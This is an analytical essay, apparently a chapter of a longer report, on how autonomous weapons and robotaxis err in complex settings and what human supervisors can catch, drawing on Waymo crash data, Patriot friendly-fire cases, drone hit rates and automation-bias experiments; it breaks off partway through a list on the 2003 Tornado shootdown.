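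The US Navy has had accidents in tests of several drone boats. In July 2025, one boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix its software, another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. The moving boat approached at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Rival US companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the two boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

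Reuters obtained videos of the collision. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told the agency that both accidents resulted from human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software, but has not publicly explained why.

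The collision shows how a machine that fails can become an obstacle for another, which a test of a single boat would not reveal. It ended with the second boat, though, so it was not a chain reaction, and two accidents are weak evidence about how large groups of machines behave.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the US sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between parts, so a failure in one quickly affects the next and leaves people too little time to work out what has happened.

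Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was ordinary, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

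Scharre argues that autonomous weapons would have both of Perrow's properties. Their software and surroundings can interact in more ways than anyone can test, and the weapons go from one attack to the next without waiting. A person who approves each attack adds slack, so that one error does not lead straight to another. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) also applies Perrow's theory to these weapons, but argues that combining people and machines may not be enough by itself. People cannot correct an interaction they cannot see, and automation sometimes gives them more work and less understanding of what the machine is doing.

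In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery accidentally shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Another Patriot had already shot down a British jet, so crews were keeping the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery reported an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for it, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. Scharre reported in 2016 that investigators still did not know why its missile had homed in on the F/A-18.

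Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion (18%) were against friendly aircraft, but they were only a tiny share of its opportunities to make that mistake. The US and its allies had 60 batteries there and flew 41,000 sorties, so batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, even an error rate of one in 10,000 would lead to 200 mistaken attacks.

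A weakness of Perrow's theory as a guide to decisions is that it predicts an accident will happen, but not whether it will take a week or a century. Even a long safe record therefore cannot refute it.

### Reliable organisations in peace and war

Some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and find that their staff are highly trained, constantly expect failure and learn from near misses. Scharre gives the example of the US Navy's submarine service, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the last of these, the USS *Thresher*, was lost, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

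This record is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in wartime. SUBSAFE protects a small number of vessels against known, stable physical dangers such as water pressure. An army at war may rush thousands of machines into the field while an enemy looks for new ways to make them fail. The US submarine service also has not fought a major naval war since 1963. Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every military with autonomous weapons to SUBSAFE's standard, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than US ones.

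The Patriot provides a wartime test, with mixed results. The system that should have identified the British jet as friendly had performed poorly in many training exercises, and official reviewers were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. After the jet was shot down, the batteries went on standby, and the Army later corrected the problems. Standby added a step before firing, but the operator in the second shootdown took that step, apparently without realising that the battery would then fire by itself.

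Even in peacetime, organisations can fail to learn from near misses. On 8 June 2025, six months before the San Francisco power cut, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Escalation between states

When the machines of two hostile states face each other, neither side can inspect or repair the other's software. Escalation is accidental if it starts with something nobody intended, such as a faulty drone sinking a patrol boat. It is inadvertent if one side acts deliberately and the other treats the act as more serious than intended. Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another faster than leaders can intervene. No such war is known to have happened, so the evidence comes from near misses and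 war games.

The best-known near miss occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five US nuclear missiles because its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

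RAND, a US research institute, ran a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game's conventional conflict, players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and they signaled resolve and commitment by choosing how autonomous to make them. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A state that shows resolve by giving its machines more autonomy leaves its leaders less time to correct a misunderstanding.

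A single game cannot show how likely such an outcome is, because something that happens in only one game in 40 could still happen in the first. The result of any such game also depends partly on its rules for how fast the machines react and what they do when provoked. The players also knew that nobody would die if they escalated. To separate the effect of speed from those of the scenario and the players, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without autonomous systems. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends more games.

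More recently, League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, described a game in which AI played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They argue that the source of escalation by AI is still unknown. Their game cannot confirm RAND's result, because it replaced RAND's human players with AI.

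## Whether errors rise with complexity

The claim that errors rise with physical complexity could mean that a machine errs more in complex places than in simple ones, that it errs more than a person would in the same place, or that its errors do more harm. One of these can be true while another is false. Suppose a robotaxi crashes once per million miles in a quiet suburb and twice downtown, while human drivers crash three times per million miles in the suburb and six times downtown. The robotaxi's crash rate doubles downtown, but it is a third of the human rate in both places.

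Crash records can test part of this for robotaxis. For weapons, the public has almost nothing to count.

### Dusk, turns and the mix of crashes

An early study seemed to show that automated cars do worse in some difficult conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 crashes of highly automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars. The matched crashes happened on the same type of road, at a similar time and day of the week, and in the same place or, where there were too few, in similar places within five miles. A statistical model then estimated which circumstances were more common in the automated cars' crashes.

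The model's results are odds ratios. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk, for example, are the number of crashes at those times divided by the number at other times. These odds were 5.25 times as high for automated cars as for human-driven cars (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79). The odds that the car was turning were 1.99 times as high (1.42 to 2.78). Most other ratios were below 1, including those for rain (0.34), driving straight ahead (0.30) and side impacts (0.17). Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that low sun and shadows interfere with the sensors and that turning requires more awareness of the surroundings than the software has, but they did not test either explanation.

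A comparison of crashes involving automated and human-driven cars concludes that automated cars are generally safer, except at dawn or dusk and in turns. But every car in the comparison had crashed, so its odds ratios describe the mix of crashes and don't show how often either kind of car crashes. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 100 crashes, 5 of them at dusk, and robotaxis have 10 crashes, 2 of them at dusk. The odds are 5 to 95 and 2 to 8, which gives an odds ratio of 4.75, although the robotaxis had 60% fewer crashes at dusk. Low ratios can also mislead, because a fleet that stays parked in heavy rain will have few crashes in the rain even if its cars would handle it badly.

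The dusk result also depends heavily on the model. In the full collection of automated-vehicle crashes, which included cars with driver-assistance systems, 3.5% happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human-driven crashes. Matching crashes by time of day removes much of the difference between dusk and other light. The remaining difference comes largely from the season, since 6 p.m. may be dusk in October but is daylight in June, or from how somebody filled in the form.

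The automated cars were often not driving themselves. In the larger collection of highly automated cars, a person was driving the automated car in 72% of the 67 crashes where it hit a human-driven car from behind. The two sets of records also had different thresholds, since California required companies to report any damage, while the human-driven crashes came from police records, which leave out many minor bumps.

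Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, addressed several of these problems and got a different result for one kind of turn. Jang used only driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, up to 576 of them, and applied several severity thresholds to make them comparable with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Turns across another vehicle's path, typically left turns in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes (23% to 46% as large).

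This is only suggestive, because a language model assigned the crash types from the companies' own descriptions, and the federal data contain nothing that could confirm its labels for this type. As a check, Jang counted every crash with a left turn or U-turn as this type. The driverless share was still lower in most versions of the comparison, but higher when Jang weighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions that robotaxis drive in.

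Both studies could be right. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted all turns and included cars with people at the controls. Neither study measured how many turns the cars made, so a fleet routed to avoid left turns would look good at them.

### Waymo against human drivers

Unlike the mix of crashes, crash rates per mile can show whether automated cars crash more often than conventional ones, but the result depends on what counts as a crash. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, calculated that automated test cars drove 42,017 miles per crash, compared with about 500,000 for conventional cars, a crash rate about twelve times as high. An analysis of Google's cars from 2009 to 2015, which Abdel-Aty and Ding cite, counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police and found 2.19 per million miles, compared with 6.06 for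 human drivers.

The most useful recent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Only 22% met this test, including the "maybes". Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which drove about 50 million miles in the period.

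The comparison group was everyone who drove in the same four urban areas, a total of 222 billion miles. Both sides excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. A ratio of 1 in this table would mean equal rates:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
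|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hits another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
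| Cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo has a clear advantage where other cars cross its path, which is a fairly complex situation. There were too few crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists to tell whether it has an advantage there.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. They counted 64 of the 372 crashes that Waymo's driverless cars had in the sample. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate at 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But people would have to report 203 of them for the two rates to be equal, which seems unlikely. Federal data on police involvement offer another check. Based on the percentages that Teoh and colleagues give, the police had some involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, somewhat more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would still leave it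 about 64% below the human rate.

Waymo's own studies cover more miles and report larger reductions. A peer-reviewed company study of 56.7 million driverless miles found 96% fewer crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. These percentages are not directly comparable with the IIHS ones, because Waymo's method adds an estimate of crashes that human drivers don't report, which raises the human rate.

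By June 2026 the fleet had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that it had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes for Waymo and 58 for the human drivers. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Insurance claims offer a measure that doesn't rely on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. However, Waymo published that analysis.

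The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, but they too relied on the company's mileage data and on crash descriptions written by the operators, some heavily redacted. They warn that crashing less often than people does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and that the data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

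These rates also describe only one company. Other operators publish little or no mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS standard before it stopped operating, but without its mileage, nobody can say whether its cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

### San Francisco and Phoenix

The best public test of whether robotaxis err more in complex places is to compare the same company's cars in different cities. Teoh and colleagues give the figures:

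| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Waymo's crash rate was 42% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, which is less dense and has fewer pedestrians, cyclists and double-parked vans. This fits the claim that errors rise with complexity, but chance could also explain the difference. There were so few crashes that a 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.8 to 2.4. Austin's figure is nearly meaningless because it is based on two crashes.

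Human drivers show the opposite pattern, crashing about half as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. This may be partly because traffic moves slowly on crowded streets, which gives drivers more time to react and makes collisions milder. Of all the crashes the companies reported, 81% in San Francisco were too minor to count, compared with 67% in Phoenix. Complexity may therefore cause more errors but fewer serious crashes.

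Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. This doesn't establish that Waymo's advantage shrinks in complex places, because the human rates were measured differently. The human figures for San Francisco cover a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city. If city streets have more crashes than the rest of the region, Waymo's true advantage there was larger. Arizona's police also record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California, which raises the human rate in Phoenix.

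Waymo says its safety record held up as it expanded into "more complex environments", including airports. It also reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. The Atlanta result is good evidence that the cars can cope with a new city. The airport claim is weaker, because a problem in a small part of the service can have little effect on the average. If 2% of a fleet's miles were at airports and the cars crashed there three times as often as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would be only 4% higher than if the airport rate were the same as elsewhere.

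In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, He, Xia and Dai (2025) looked for difficult conditions directly, using California crash reports, records of emergency braking by driverless taxis in China and a questionnaire. They list adverse environments, weekdays and roads with several lanes among the risk factors. But an emergency stop is often the right response to someone else's mistake, so braking records show where driving is hard rather than where the software errs.

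### How much harm the errors do

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and no deaths in 50 million miles. The absence of deaths is weak evidence of a lower death rate, because the human drivers were involved in only about one fatal crash per 45 million miles.

Part of the difference in injuries arises because many driverless cars are empty, not because of how they drive. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside to be hurt. Across all driverless operators, Jang found that people were injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. When somebody was on board the driverless car, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Sending cars out empty does prevent occupant injuries, but a fleet that drives many empty miles also adds traffic,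 which can cause more crashes.

Driverless cars were also stationary more often than human-driven cars in two types of crash. When vehicles collided while crossing each other's paths, the driverless car was standing still in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. A stationary car does less damage than a moving one, but it may still have stopped in the wrong place. Jang's data do not show whether the driverless cars had stopped sensibly or got stuck.

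Crash statistics miss errors that end without a collision. None of these rates include the delays that stalled Waymo cars caused in the San Francisco power cut, or a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone. The IIHS comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes.

### Why weapons have no public error rate

Calculating an error rate requires a count of errors and a count of opportunities to make them, and both are missing for weapons. US robotaxi companies have had to report crashes to the government since 2021, and the government publishes the reports, but no army has a similar duty.

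To count errors, investigators would have to establish whom or what a weapon hit, whether that was a lawful target, and whether software made the choice. The evidence is often behind enemy lines or destroyed in the explosion. Even the question of whether software made the choice can stay unresolved for years. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* notes that it was unclear whether Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones had ever operated fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises their missions.

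Counting opportunities for error is harder still. A fair error rate would include every farmer, bus and ambulance that the software examined and correctly left alone, and armies do not publish those records. They have good reason not to, since an enemy could exploit knowledge of what fools a weapon. The software also changes quickly. CSIS describes Ukrainian engineers frequently retraining their models as Russian camouflage and decoys change, so a rate measured in spring might be out of date by autumn.

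### Drone hit rates under jamming

The closest substitute for an error rate is a hit rate. In its 2025 report on Ukraine, CSIS states that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. This guidance helps because Russian jammers can cut the radio link within 200 to 300 m of valuable equipment, and pilots may have to steer by a signal that arrives two or three seconds late. With "last mile" guidance, the pilot can confirm the target from beyond the jammer's range, so losing the link afterwards matters little.

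The size of the gain is less certain. CSIS published no trial data and relied on people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies who agreed the figures were right. Some of those companies sell the guidance systems. The same report says that highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30–50% of missions, so for them the improvement would be closer to a doubling. Units may also use guided and unguided drones against different targets. A success means only that the drone struck within a "reasonable radius" of its target, so it may hit a tank without disabling it.

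Sources also disagree about whether drones can hit moving targets. Drone makers told CSIS that one widely used system can hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones cannot yet hit moving trucks.

Still, the direction of the effect is believable, and it counts against the simple claim that errors rise with complexity. Jamming makes the surroundings harder for every drone, but it disrupts drones that need a human pilot the most, so giving the machine more to do reduces errors in this case.

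A high hit rate shows that a drone can reach its assigned object, but not that the object was a lawful target. Suppose pilots pick the wrong vehicle in 10 of every 100 launches. With a hit rate of 15%, the drones hit 1.5 wrong vehicles on average, and with 75% they hit 7.5. The share of wrong vehicles among the hits is 10% in both cases. Better guidance reduces stray explosions, but it also makes drones more likely to hit the vehicles that pilots chose by mistake.

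Target selection is also the step that difficult surroundings affect most. CSIS lists fog, dense cities, decoys and camouflage among the conditions that still confuse both recognition software and people.

### Open sky and close combat

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that how much a weapon may do alone should depend on its surroundings. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a person at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns, and that more data and computing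 power will not close that gap because AI computes but does not judge.

Ramos's own experience complicates the argument. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

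Human judgement thus failed in the setting where Ramos considers it essential. Several sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, since soldiers who expect an enemy are more likely to see one. Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He doesn't object to giving the person making the decision better information, but he does object to removing that person from it.

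We can't tell from one mistake how often soldiers err, or whether a machine would have done better on that ridge. Ramos's dividing line is also too simple if it depends only on clutter. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets in open sky, where there were few objects, but they were hard to tell apart and the crews had little time.

In 2023, Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the assumption that people are the better judges. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and does what he intends. He says decades of psychological research show that real people fall short of this, particularly in dangerous and uncertain situations such as combat. Compassion may restrain some soldiers, but in his view stress and anger do more harm than compassion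 prevents. He also thinks the laws of war require less understanding of other people's intentions than critics suppose.

From this Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. His evidence about human judgement is strong, but it does not show that the machines will be accurate. His confidence in them rests on a forecast of rapid progress in sensors and AI. The biases he describes could also affect the people who decide what a weapon should attack. Heller says that a machine only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so a biased rule would affect every copy of the weapon.

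Heller and Ramos agree that people make terrible mistakes in combat but disagree about whether a machine should correct the person's decision or replace it. Neither has the error rates that would settle the question.

### What the records can support

The records provide fairly good evidence for one of the comparisons needed to test whether errors rise with complexity. On surface streets in the cities where it operates, Waymo's fleet crashes and injures people less often per mile than the average human driver. Different researchers found this using police reports and insurance claims, and the gap is too large for known flaws in the data to explain. The finding does not extend to other companies or to freeways.

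It is not yet known whether the same cars make more errors in complex places. San Francisco's higher crash rate suggests they do, but crashes per mile are a poor measure. A mile of empty road counts the same as a mile of crowded junctions, which gives a car more chances to err. As with stopped school buses, a better test would count errors per encounter, such as per left turn or per roadworks zone, and include errors that hurt nobody. Waymo's cars record much of the data this test needs, but the company does not publish it.

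The records on weapons show that software can often guide a drone to a target a person has chosen. They do not show whether software chooses targets better or worse than a soldier, either in open sky or on a city street.

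## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

Nobody knows how often weapons choose the wrong target, so armies rely on people to catch the mistakes. Robotaxi companies also rely on people when their software gets stuck. To catch an error, a supervisor needs time to judge, information that does not come from the machine, an understanding of what the machine is doing, the authority to refuse, and a safe way to stop it. An error can get through if any one of these is missing.

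Of the things a human supervisor needs, information independent of the software is the easiest to overlook. A supervisor who looks at the same camera picture the software uses sees the same glare. If the software sends only a cropped picture with a box labelled "tank", the supervisor can reject the label when the box contains a tree, but cannot know about a school just outside the frame.

A supervisor who doesn't understand a machine may trust it too little or too much. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an imaginary case in which software advises an air traffic controller on the landing order of aircraft. If the advice takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore it, even when it is right, or follow it without understanding it. The exercise helps designers look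 for such problems, but it does not measure how often they occur.

A supervisor's authority to refuse can also be weaker than it looks. An officer who has to justify every refusal, but never an approval, will probably refuse less often. Stopping is not always safe, either. A drone with enough fuel can hold fire and keep circling, but a robotaxi that stops on a tram line creates a new danger.

### Approval and veto

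A machine with a person in the loop needs that person's approval to act, so it does nothing if the person does not respond in time. A machine with a person on the loop goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time.

Suppose a machine proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The supervisor spots half of the wrong ones they examine and never rejects a right one. These are the results if they have time to examine 80 of the proposals, or only 20:

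| Rule | Proposals examined | Right actions carried out | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 80 | 72 | 4 |
| Veto | 80 | 90 | 6 |
| Approval | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Veto | 20 | 90 | 9 |

When time is short, a supervisor who can only veto a system's actions stops hardly any errors, while one who must approve each action blocks most of the useful actions as well as errors. Losing useful actions may be acceptable for strikes on parked lorries, which can wait, but not for a ship under missile attack, where failing to take one correct action could sink the ship.

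A hurried supervisor may also approve the other 80 proposals without examining them. The machine then carries out 90 right actions and 9 wrong ones, as it would if the supervisor only had a veto. An army that requires approval for every strike can therefore have the same error rate as one that only lets supervisors veto strikes.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. More accurate machines can make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand times, a person can check it all week without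 finding a mistake.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then got advice from what the survey described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

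People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. In a statistical model, the chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But switching is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The participants also had good reason to want help, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than chance. People who did well in practice switched less.

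In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0%.

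Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. For rounds with wrong advice only, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2% in a model that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing, while the public switched about equally often in both cases.

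The researchers suggest that military training helps, but they cannot show this because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were volunteers from a single academy. The test also made automation bias less likely than it would be in many real jobs, because everyone had to commit to their own answer before hearing the AI's, whereas a supervisor usually sees the machine's answer first. Asking supervisors for their own judgement before showing them the machine's may be a simple safeguard when there is time.

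Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, a sign of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. This figure is probably far too high, because it seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, many of whom had been right to begin with.

Still, people sometimes reject good information from a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Telling the crew to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped.

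### Losing attention and taking back control

Watching a machine that rarely fails is hard. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Supervisors of automated systems also get less practice at doing the task themselves, so they may be least skilled when they have to take over.

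Uber's safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and looked up only about a second before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent such lapses. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn, and managers rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing camera.

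Even an attentive driver needs time to take over. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving, many of them in simulators. The average driver took about 2.7 seconds to respond, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else. The Uber car sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. At its speed of 44 mph, a car travels 53 m in 2.7 seconds.

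Drivers also need time to regain full control after they touch the brake or the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer as steadily as usual again. In a study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who could take over in their own time, without an emergency, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so.

A warning ten seconds before the driver must take over gives most, but not all, drivers enough time to respond. The car can give this warning when its software detects that it is about to reach its limits, such as the end of a mapped road. A miscalculation usually comes with no warning, because the software has not detected the error. The driver has to notice it without help and respond in whatever time is left.

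### How many machines one person can supervise

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can run alone and how long the person takes to deal with it:

machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

If a drone can fly for 10 minutes between decisions and each decision takes 30 seconds, one supervisor can handle 20 others before the first needs attention again, or 21 in total. If the drones move from open country to a cluttered town, where they can fly for only a minute before finding something that needs a decision, the limit falls to 3. If decisions in the town also take twice as long, it falls to 2.

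These limits hold only if the person works without a pause and requests arrive one after another. If the person should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the first limit drops from 21 to 14 and the second from 3 to 2. Even then, when requests arrive together, some have to wait.

The formula also shows how little time an operator has for each decision if an army assigns them too many drones. Suppose one operator supervises all 21 drones over the town. Each drone needs a decision after a minute alone, and the operator has to serve the other 20 in that minute, so each decision gets three seconds. The operator still approves every strike, but can't examine any of them properly in that time.

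### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Remote assistance workers see a robotaxi's camera images and respond to its requests for help, but the software still drives, so they cannot prevent a sudden collision. Even a quick response would come too late, since a car at 25 mph travels about 55 m in five seconds.

Companies have published little about how often their cars need help. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said in November 2023 that the company's cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on complex city streets. One worker could handle at most 25 to 50 such cars by the supervision formula. Cruise said it had one worker for every 15 to 20 cars, which left some room for several requests to arrive at once. No normal margin would have covered a surge like the one during San Francisco's power cut, when requests from Waymo's cars queued for answers.

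Remote workers make mistakes as well as correct them. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 had correctly stopped at first, but a remote worker then wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

The wrong answer points to a weakness in the arrangement, though one case is not enough to estimate an error rate. The worker had to answer a narrow question from a distance, and the car treated the answer as permission to go. A safer rule would make it harder to cancel a stop than to order one. For example, a second worker could be required to confirm that a bus has no signals on, although this would lengthen the queue.

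### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The British investigators' published summary of their findings on the first, a Royal Air Force Tornado, shows how a crew can make the final decision without being able to correct the machine.

1. In the night of 22–23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, was not working. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had seemed normal to the two men on board.
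2. As the jet descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer judged this from features such as speed, height and angle of descent. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world.
3. The battery queried the jet's IFF equipment and got no reply, as The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* describes.
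4. The crew could not easily check with anyone else. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the battery was operating on its own.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They concluded that a missile was heading for them and fired under their self-defence rules, as the British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament.
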